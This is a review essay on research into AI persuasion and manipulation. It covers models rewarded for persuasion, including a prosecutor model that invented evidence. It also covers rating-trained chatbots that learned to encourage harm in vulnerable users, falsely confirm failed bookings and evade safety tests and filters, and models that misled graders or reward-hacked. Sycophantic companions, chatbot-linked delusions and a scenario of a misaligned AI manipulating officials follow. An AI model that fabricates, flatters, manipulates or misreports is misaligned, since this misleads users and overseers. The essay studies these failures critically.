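*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports a test in which training a model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive, but training it on preferences did not. The researchers started with a small Llama model with most of its refusals removed, and trained it on conspiracy websites until it would comply with a request to be more persuasive. They then trained it on a collection of persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, teaching it to favour whichever had changed earlier readers' views more. The 835 American participants read texts on ten political issues from one of these three versions, GPT-4 or a neutral source.

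Training on the persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained version. Training the model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments added 0.03, which is not a detectable gain, so this kind of training does not necessarily make a model more persuasive.

However, this version of preference training did not use people's reactions to the model's own arguments, which the argument from reward relies on, because the pairs came from the same existing collection as the imitation data. The participants also read finished texts and could not reply. GPT-4's texts persuaded them no more than neutral ones did, which suggests that this setting would detect only fairly large improvements.

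### Reinforcement learning with a model as the audience

Full reinforcement learning needs far more attempts at persuasion, so researchers have used a language model as the listener. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* bases its training on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a sender can influence a perfectly rational receiver by choosing what information to reveal.

Suppose the bank's loan suits 30 of every 100 customers who ask about it, and the customers know this. A customer signs only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it suits her. If the assistant tells her nothing, she does not sign. If it recommends the loan to exactly the people it suits, 30 sign. If it also recommends the loan to 30 of the other 70, then 60 customers get a recommendation, and the loan suits half of them. Each of the 60 correctly estimates a 50% chance that the loan suits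 her and signs, even if she knows how the assistant decides who gets a recommendation. The assistant has doubled its sales without anyone making a mistake in reasoning, and half of the people who signed have a loan that does not suit them.

The training reward is the sender's gain from having sent its message:

r(ω, m, a) = v(a, ω) − v̂(μ₀)

ω is the true state of the world, such as whether the loan suits the customer, m is the message, and a is what the receiver does after reading it. v(a, ω) is the value of that action to the sender. μ₀ is the receiver's belief before reading the message, and v̂(μ₀) is the value the sender could expect if the receiver acted on that belief alone. In the loan example, a signature is worth 1 and the assistant could expect 0 without a message, so the reward for each signature is 1.

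In the experiments, the sender argued for claims taken mostly from online debates, and the receiver chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Moving the receiver from the third position to the fifth counted as a gain of 2. The sender's payoff depended only on the position the receiver chose, not on whether the claim was true.

The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on about 2,700 such cases, with a larger Llama model as the receiver. Over three rounds of argument, the smaller model's average gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 steps on the seven-step scale. This was close to the 0.44 gained by a Llama model with 70 billion weights that hadn't received this training, but far below the 1.27 gained by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also without it. With only one message, the small model gained almost nothing before or after training.

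The experiment tested persuasion on language models, not people. The 45 people the researchers recruited only read transcripts and judged whether the receiving model had reacted sensibly. The choice of receiver also affected the scores far more than the training did. When the researchers replaced the Llama receiver with a Mistral model of similar size, the untrained sender's gain rose from 0.21 to 1.34, and the trained sender's reached 1.67. The trained sender still did better with the new receiver, which suggests that it had learned more than the quirks of one model. But if two language models differ this much in how easily they are persuaded, neither is a safe guide to how much a person's opinion would change.

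*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games (2026)* tries to make the receiver behave more like a person by rewarding a language model for updating its beliefs as mathematical models of human judgement predict. One of these models has separate settings for how much weight someone gives to new evidence and to their existing beliefs. This could correct a receiver that is too easily convinced, but it would not make the receiver tired, flattered or afraid of losing a job.

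### A prosecutor rewarded for convictions

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the claim that rewarding a model for persuasion leads it to manipulate. It used trials held at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor and a larger Qwen model played a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when it invented something. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, it was rewarded for how much the juror's stated probability of convicting rose over three rounds.

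Among jurors who started out putting the probability of guilt at 10%, the Qwen model with 8 billion weights raised that probability by an average of 37 percentage points before training. After 100 training steps it raised it by 86, which left them almost certain of guilt. Training also increased behaviours that nobody had told the models to adopt. Inventions rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the models misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror harder, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

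False evidence appeared in nearly every trial when the models had trained against sceptical jurors, and in 73% of trials when they had trained against jurors who started at 50%. This fits the argument that the pressure towards manipulation is greatest where honest reasons fall short. The trained models also made substantially more false claims when the researchers tested them in roles they had never trained in, as an estate agent and as a nutritionist advising a patient.

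Wei and colleagues looked for the cause in 8,800 conversations from models given various instructions. Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure were among the tactics most strongly linked to larger shifts in the juror's belief, but so was logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could reinforce whichever was easiest for the model to find.

The models did not always identify their inventions as false. When the researchers showed them invented claims, the trained models labelled more of them true than the untrained ones did, and more still while playing the prosecutor. So some of the false claims were errors that training had made more common, with no plan to deceive. Checking a model's written reasoning for such a plan would miss these errors, but they would mislead people just as much.

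Human jurors might have reacted differently, because a language model may raise its stated belief when a message urges it to, just as it follows other instructions. The same model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles.

### Harder targets

Other researchers have made the simulated person harder to persuade. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* gave its simulated people hidden reasons for resisting, such as a dislike of pressure or a view tied to their identity, and instructed them to become permanently resistant to any tactic that the persuader had used more than twice without progress.

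A small Qwen model won full agreement from simulated people in 52.5% of 120 scenarios after being rewarded both for the outcome and for each turn that made the person more receptive. The best version trained only on outcomes managed 35.8%. The best of five models without this training, a group that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, managed 25.8%. Outright refusals were rare for every system, at 4% to 11%. The trained model did better mainly because it brought more undecided people to a yes, so fewer of its conversations ended without a decision. There is little sign that it could win over people who were set on refusing.

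Researchers can also reward agreement that lasts. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation (2026)* trained a system to ask simulated people for charitable donations and penalised it when they changed their minds. Versions trained with the penalty tended to have fewer or smaller reversals. This is a first step towards rewarding lasting influence, which earlier objections held to be difficult, although both the donors and their reversals were simulated.

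### How well the tests support the argument from reward

There is good evidence from both real and simulated conversations that rewarding a model for persuasion makes it more persuasive, and the gain is large for small models. The evidence that the reward also leads to manipulation comes mostly from simulations. With real people, using the reward model to choose persuasive replies lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points, much less than the 16-point drop from instructing GPT-4o to use information.

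One reason may be that the reward model could only choose among replies written by an otherwise unchanged model. Reinforcement learning removes that limit by changing what the model writes, and with it the prosecutor's inventions increased sixfold. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning to reward a model for changing real people's opinions. The work on the mental-health chatbot Ash came closer, but its target was return visits.

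The systems learned to say more, make things up and push harder, as a human salesman might. None of them gained control over people. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal information would shift people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average conversation. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share. Among people who were initially opposed, the shift was about 26 points. That is a large change for one short conversation, but the researchers measured it immediately afterwards. When they followed up with people who had talked to GPT-4o in the first experiment, about 40% of the original effect remained after a month.

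## What happens when a model is rewarded for approval or attention?

Few companies train a chatbot to change opinions. Far more reward one for good ratings, return visits or time spent, without intending to manipulate anybody. But the chatbot's replies still affect its reward through the user's state of mind, so the argument from reward applies here too. Ratings and visits are gameable feedback, meaning that a system can raise them by influencing users instead of serving them better. Often the easiest way to do so is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy.

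### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

Williams and Carroll ran the founding experiment on user ratings, in which models learned to single out a vulnerable 2% of users. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The conversations covered four settings, with about 128,000 different openings.

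| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem, such as drug use or violent urges | Support for what they wanted to do | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Conversations with no mention of an error | Say that the booking had gone through, or put the user off the trip |
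| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The later replies, if they had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In each round of training, the current model talked to the users, and the researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. An algorithm then made the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely, and the adjusted model started the next round. The algorithm needs only one rating per reply. Many other methods need comparisons of two replies to the same message, which companies rarely get from ordinary users.

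The model was almost harmless at the start, apart from some bad advice in the third setting. Within a few rounds it was behaving badly, and it got worse with further training. In the puzzle-game experiments, reward could only strengthen behaviour that sometimes turned up by chance, so Williams and Carroll were surprised that safety training had not made harmful replies too rare to be learned. They suspect that the algorithm could learn from subtle differences between replies that were all still harmless.

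At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for the failed booking, because users can't see what the booking tool did. It is much less plausible for personal problems, since many people with a drug habit would not approve of a counsellor who encouraged it. The researchers therefore reran that setting with a mixture of gameable users, who rewarded encouragement, and others, who rewarded sound advice. Background notes in the conversation hinted that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

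When 2% of users were gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else suitable advice. When the researchers showed it the same user twice and changed only the description of his character, it gave one harmful reply and one responsible reply. The result held even when the notes did not call the gameable users gullible, so the particular hint did not matter much. As in the invented example of the 2%, treating the two groups differently earns the highest rating.

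### Why the tests and safeguards failed

Williams and Carroll tested the trained models with standard public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Even the models whose users had all been gameable often scored no worse than before training, and the model that targeted 2% of users was indistinguishable from the original on these tests. The test questions are general and don't contain the cues that trigger the bad behaviour. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and triggers later, although here the behaviour came from training and nobody planted it.

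They then tried two safeguards. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, harm in the personal-problems setting hardly fell. The extra training did improve the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the safeguard was working.

The other safeguard used GPT-4o mini to filter out conversations it judged harmful before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried several versions, including one that followed a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, with the filter in place, the model stopped lying about bookings, which the filter could recognise, and instead learned to talk users out of travelling,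 for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users may never suspect this kind of manipulation, whereas they would discover a false booking when they arrived at the airport without a ticket.

The filter also failed in a way that is harder to fix. On personal problems and politics, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that the filter let through. So a bank might not be able to end a manipulative tactic by withdrawing the reward whenever its reviewers spotted it.

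The model's written reasoning would not have reliably warned an overseer either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason in writing before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. It often treated deceiving people as acceptable if the deception supposedly benefited them. Training had not rewarded the reasoning itself, but the reasoning had still changed to fit the rewarded behaviour.

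All the users in this experiment were simulated. They gave the ratings that their instructions implied, so the experiment shows what follows if some people reward harmful replies but doesn't measure how many people do. Williams and Carroll accept that the setting with harmful advice is unrealistic. They found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, but even the largest of these, with 27 billion weights, is small by current standards. They also tried rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps. That training was too unstable to produce more harm than the short version, so the prediction that longer horizons make manipulation worse remains untested in this setting.

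Users can also influence a model through their feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model spread false information to others. A company that trains on ratings therefore has to worry about malicious feedback as well as a model that exploits its users.

### Models that mislead their graders

Paid graders should be harder to manipulate than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will grade it. It can still learn tricks that work on most people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this using a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the reward approximates human ratings. They gave 35 people three minutes to check a model's answer about a long text, and 10 students ten minutes to check a program. Training raised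 approval of the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved its accuracy. The share of wrong answers that graders accepted rose by 24.1 points for the texts and 18.3 for the programs. The models had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the graders' simple checks. One detector was nearly perfect at recognising a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

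*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a successor to this work, describes a similar failure. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that they knew could be hacked this way, and the misbehaviour spread far beyond those tasks. In 27% of attempts, they flagged reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader. The model still did no worse than before on their routine automated audit and many standard tests.

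### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem when it released a flattering version of GPT-4o. The company said the update combined changes to its use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. It usually finds thumbs-up and thumbs-down data useful, because a thumbs-down tends to mean something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

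OpenAI's checks before release resembled those that failed in the simulations. The new version generally did well on the standard tests, but none of them was designed to track sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in the trial reacted favourably, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had probably helped to cause the sycophancy and now helped the update pass.

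The problem was obvious two days after the release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and then withdrew the update. It later acknowledged that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had realised a year before.

This episode is the best evidence that approval ratings can distort a widely used model, but OpenAI called its assessment an early one, and its account includes no test that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That change would discourage flattery that people soon regret, but it would not help someone like Alice in the diet example, who ended up satisfied because the assistant had changed what she wanted.

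### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

Williams and Carroll had to assume that some people reward replies that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for such people among real users. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read and rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

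The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They rated the potential for each as none, mild, moderate or severe. Distortion of reality counted as severe when Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, and severe ratings were rarer for the other two problems. The researchers calculate that at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 rated severe for distortion of reality.

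The problems were most common in conversations on personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three problems, as were about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The figure for software development, which made up about 40% of all use, was below 1%.

In conversations that could distort users' view of reality, Claude rarely made things up outright. More often, it agreed too readily or gave precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely. In some of the worst cases, it told people over dozens of messages that ordinary events such as technical glitches proved a conspiracy against them. Users usually asked for this confirmation and built on it, and most of these conversations became more extreme. In conversations about relationships, Claude called users' partners toxic or narcissistic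 and told users to leave them, or wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word.

Some users showed that they had adopted a false belief, and a few acted on it by ending relationships or confronting the people they suspected. The researchers found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, which they think is an underestimate because people who act on bad advice may never come back to say so. Other users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

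Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations classified as moderate or severe for any of the three problems received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted or judged against their own values, probably because many had already noticed and regretted it. Training a model on these ratings could therefore encourage harm that users don't notice, although it would discourage harm that they recognise.

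The ratings do not prove that distorted answers please people more than honest ones would have. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who come for reassurance may also give high ratings whatever they hear.

A company can soften the effect by training a reward model on more than raw ratings. The researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 messages designed to invite problematic answers, and the reward model selected the replies it scored highest. These were about as problematic as replies picked at random, so the reward model did little to encourage or discourage such replies.

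The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The sharpest rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the overall increase was spread over months, and the researchers could not say how much of it came from the models. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have started to leave ratings.

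These figures are rough. The automated ratings came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. At a rate of one conversation in 1,300, a few false alarms per thousand would change the result a lot. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over weeks. Users of other chatbots may differ from Claude's.

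### Companions that do not want to say goodbye

Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extras or adverts, so the companies behind them have a direct interest in keeping users' attention. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. In records from three chat services, users said goodbye to the chatbot before closing the app in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones.

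The researchers tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged each app's replies to 200 of these goodbyes.

| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average across the first five was 37.4%. Most often, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. It also sometimes claimed to need the user, demanded an answer, or hinted at something interesting still to come. In about one in eight manipulative replies, the companion acted out holding the user back or implied that the user needed permission to leave.

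An experiment then tested whether a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can keep people talking. After chatting for 15 minutes, 1,161 American adults said goodbye and received one of six replies. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, people stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

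Curiosity explained the extra time people stayed after the hint of one more thing, and anger explained many of the extra messages in every manipulated group. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the prolonged conversations and found that people repeated their wish to leave in about three-quarters of them. Many replied out of politeness, and some comforted the chatbot. The chatbot's tactics are manipulation in the sense used here because they use people's manners and curiosity to override a decision they have already made.

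The size of the effect depends partly on the comparison. The polite farewell closed the conversation, while the other replies all invited an answer. A friendly question with no emotional pressure might also have kept people talking for a while, but the researchers did not test one. Participants could continue for at most ten more minutes, on an unfamiliar app, so the experiment is weak evidence of how such tactics affect someone who has used the same AI companion for two years.

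It is also unclear how the apps came to behave like this. Designers may have asked for it, or training for engagement may have produced it. The models may also have been imitating needy lovers from fiction, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai let people talk to a huge range of fictional characters. Flourish, the only app with no manipulative replies, is a well-being service that sold no extras. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. That fits the idea that incentives matter. But Chai, which carries adverts and sells extras, used these tactics less than a quarter as often as PolyBuzz, so the business model is not the whole explanation.

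The tactics can hurt the company as well. In a final experiment, they made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, criticise it to others and hold its maker legally responsible. Clingy and coercive replies did the most damage, so a system rewarded for keeping users for months might learn to avoid them. It would have less reason to stop hinting that it has one more thing to share, a tactic that kept people chatting the longest and annoyed only 4% of those who stayed to reply.

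### Delusions linked to chatbots

The most serious harm people have attributed to agreeable chatbots is delusion, a false belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. Delusions are common in psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. Press reports of "AI psychosis" multiplied in 2025, and some cases have led to lawsuits.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families did. An AI model labelled the messages and agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with one another. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

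One user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the message into one conversation after another. The chatbot told the user that this had created a kind of consciousness. Conversations tended to run much longer after either side had expressed love or friendship. If such messages cause people to stay, a system rewarded for time spent would learn to produce more of them, but Moore and colleagues point out that long use may instead lead to such messages.

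These 19 people took part because something had gone badly wrong. Without similar records from heavy users who came to no harm, nobody can tell how unusual so much sycophancy is or whether it caused the harm. The logs do show behaviour that ordinary tests miss. *DelusionEval* (2026), which introduces a test for such behaviour, argues that evaluations need long conversations with vulnerable people, which general chat collections lack.

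Researchers in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for harm from chatbots. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) reports that they mainly found worsened delusions, with some possible cases of worsened mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Moore and colleagues put the number of patients affected at 38.

A larger search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee covered 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the researchers classified 28 of them (about one in 7,700) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The true number could be considerably higher, since chatbot use appears in a record only if the patient brought it up or a clinician asked.

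Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the Vanderbilt research, breaks down the 28 cases. In 18 of them, the chatbot amplified symptoms the patient already had. In six, the chatbot was the subject of the delusion. It appeared to have set off new symptoms in only three, and in the last case it helped the patient build up a harmful story.

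For 61% of the 28 patients, this was their first episode of psychosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. She believes there is evidence that chatbots can worsen psychosis in such people. But people who were already falling ill would also turn to chatbots for answers, and clinicians saw the same pattern with search engines before chatbots existed.

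The Vanderbilt researchers also noted that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence against that model, because more than half of the period came after its release and chatbot use was growing quickly throughout. Even at a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 cases would have come after the release.

Individual case reports have the same difficulty. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted his doctors. They attribute his illness to drugs, so the chatbot may have made him harder to treat without causing the illness.

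Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, suggest that a chatbot could contribute by copying the person's language, producing material tailored to them, and approving of their ideas without checking them against reality. The person would take this as confirmation and go further, and the chatbot would follow. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a similar interaction between a vulnerable user and a chatbot that flatters and makes things up. Both explanations are presented as hypotheses. They fit the logs and the escalating Claude conversations well, but nobody has yet tested them on patients.

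There is better evidence that chatbots respond badly to people with delusions. An earlier report in Psychiatric News describes an evaluation in which every version of ChatGPT tested gave some inappropriate replies to messages typical of psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes another test with simulated users, in which chatbots were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user expressed it indirectly. The review found six other articles on AI psychosis, all of them conceptual.

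*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish whether such replies cause psychosis or make it worse. It also notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description, not a recognised diagnosis. Establishing cause would take studies that follow people at high risk from before their symptoms begin and record how much they use chatbots and what the chatbots tell them.

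## How far could AI influence over people go?

No harm that researchers have measured so far comes close to mind control. The dispute is about whether AI, or whoever directs it, could gain decisive power over people without that. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that this has come true in experiments, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters, but doubts that it has come true anywhere else.

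Part of the disagreement is over what counts as persuasion. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) counts building relationships, holding attention and founding ideologies as persuasion, as well as winning arguments. Linch's best guess is that, by this definition, AI in September 2026 ranked between an average person and an average professional, such as a salesperson making sales. Linch accepts the experimental results but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to achieve outside the laboratory.

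### The missing effects

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts for the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the adverts had changed many minds, Republicans would have done better than the polls predicted, because polls partly miss late swings. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

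This is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Many things influence an election, and Republicans might have done slightly worse without the adverts. Unlike the chatbots in the experiments, adverts made with AI also cannot reply to a voter's objections.

One campaign came closer to the experiments by using a chatbot to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed for an hour or more. If every reply had led to a conversation as effective as the ones about tuition fees, which won over about 20 people in 100, then out of 100,000 voters, 1,700 would have replied and 340 would have changed their minds. In an experiment where all 100,000 took part, 20,000 would have.

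Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is the easy part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign that needed to persuade 10,000 voters would spend $480,000 to $750,000 instead of $1 million, which would help in a close race but would not transform elections.

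Foreign propagandists have had the same trouble. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Tadepalli notes that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. *Don't panic yet*, an essay on the 2024 elections, concludes that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted. Jones and Bergen suggest that language models may add little because advertisers, campaigns and governments had been refining persuasion long before the models existed.

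These failures are a weaker guide to assistants that already have people's attention. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out some of the more worrying possibilities, such as an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations. The eight-week stealth experiment tested an everyday assistant and found almost no effect, but it covered only one policy. Influence over a handful of officials would not show up in polls.

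Linch also thinks experiments understate what models can do, because ethics limits the methods researchers can use. GPT-4o's arguments ranked around the 78th percentile when OpenAI had contractors rate them against human arguments of the kind found on r/ChangeMyView. The Zurich accounts, which lied about who they were, reached the 98th percentile on the forum itself. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI measured contractors' opinions and the Zurich study counted users who said they had changed their minds. The Zurich system also chose the best of sixteen replies each time.

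### Evolved resistance and rival persuaders

People have been persuading and deceiving each other for as long as they have had language, and those who were easily fooled presumably did worse. Evolution should therefore have left few simple tricks that make a person obey a stranger, the way a software flaw can let a hacker take over a computer. Past searches for such tricks fit this view. In the 1950s and 1960s, the CIA's MKUltra programme tested drugs and other supposed methods of mind control and found nothing reliable, although its research was not careful.

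The same reasoning led some people to expect that AI would surpass humans at persuasion long after mathematics, an ability evolution never selected for. AI has since beaten expert persuaders, so humans were evidently not at the limit of persuasive ability. But most of the AI's lead came from supplying information faster than people can type, and nothing suggests that it had found a hidden weakness in its listeners. So far, the evolutionary argument has been right about how much power AI would have over people, although it was wrong about how AI would rank against human persuaders.

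People sometimes believe things against overwhelming evidence. Some patients with brain damage, for example, are certain that impostors have replaced their families. But nobody knows how to cause a particular belief of this kind on purpose. Cult leaders come closer, since they change what members want over months of close contact, often while cutting them off from anyone who disagrees. A companion app could provide that contact, but cutting users off from other people would be much harder unless they were already lonely.

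Competition limits persuaders too. If both sides in an election have equally good systems, their efforts may largely cancel out. In the conspiracy experiments, a second AI's rebuttal undid the first AI's whole effect. This protection works only if people hear both sides, and it is weaker when one side has a better system or controls the channel. Even when the efforts cancel out, the public may be worse off, because people who can find an expert-sounding case for any position may stop listening to arguments and go by whether the speaker seems to be on their side.

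### Ideologies that keep their members

Some researchers worry more about slow changes in whole societies than about sudden conversions. Religions and political movements grow by winning converts and keeping members, but they struggle with both. Beliefs change as they pass from parents to children, members drift away and movements split. AI could reduce these losses by giving each member a tutor or companion that answers doubts at any hour and never departs from the official view.

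AI could help movements keep their members even without superpersuasion. If a movement loses 3% of its members a year and an AI tutor cuts the loss to 1%, after 30 years it would still have 74% of its original members instead of 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an effect too small to notice in any one year could matter a great deal over a generation. Large movements would also have the most money and the most data on what keeps people loyal. This could lead to fewer and more dogmatic ideologies, whose members avoid everyone else's AI for fear of manipulation.

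Governments could use the same tools to make authoritarian rule more stable. A dictatorship needs many loyal people to write propaganda and censor critics, and AI can do much of that work cheaply. Governments already care about chatbots' answers. In 2017 two chatbots in China gave answers critical of the Communist Party, and their operators took them down and modified them.

There is little direct evidence for this argument. Experiments on persuasion mostly measure how far people move towards a new view, not how well an AI keeps them in an old one. People who live with constant propaganda often repeat the official line without believing it, and clumsy propaganda invites ridicule. Earlier technologies are an uncertain guide because their effects were mixed and, unlike AI, they couldn't be used to answer one person's doubts in private. Some people blame the printing press for Europe's religious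 wars and radio for the rise of fascism, but both also spread accurate knowledge.

### A few people in powerful positions

Average effects on the public matter less if a system can concentrate on the few people who decide whether a country goes to war or a company releases a new model. A system only slightly more persuasive than the best humans might then be enough to have a large effect. The heads of AI companies would be natural first targets, because they control the systems and have reason to think well of them. Many people in history have also gained enormous power partly by winning others over. An AI could support several ambitious people at once, then focus on whichever of them made progress.

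However, powerful people have rivals, staff and journalists around them who notice strange behaviour and push back. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and most people with similar ambitions never got one. An AI could also wait for a crisis, but people might discover its attempts to influence them in the meantime.

The danger depends on how suspicious the attempts look. Suppose, in an invented example, that a system approaches 20 officials separately and has a 10% chance of winning over each one. It has about an 88% chance of winning over at least one. But if each official also has a 5% chance of recognising the attempt and reporting it, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will do so. Approaching more officials makes both success and exposure more likely. Attempts that look like manipulation would therefore probably come to light, but attempts that look like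 good advice might not.

### The trusted adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay from early 2026, argues that officials will trust a powerful AI because they have benefited from trusting it before. The essay says people are wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch.

In the essay's main example, an AI tells a politician that a long-serving adviser is secretly undermining him. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now his chief of staff, a think tank report and emails from constituents all seem to support the claim, but all three trace back to the AI in some way. When he asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives him the weakest arguments available.

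The scenario assumes AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and is trying to make officials believe particular falsehoods, perhaps because someone tampered with its training or because it developed aims of its own. If it could get officials to accept surprising but plausible claims, such as that a colleague is disloyal, it would not need to convince them of absurd ones, such as that one plus one is three, and the essay does not suggest that it could.

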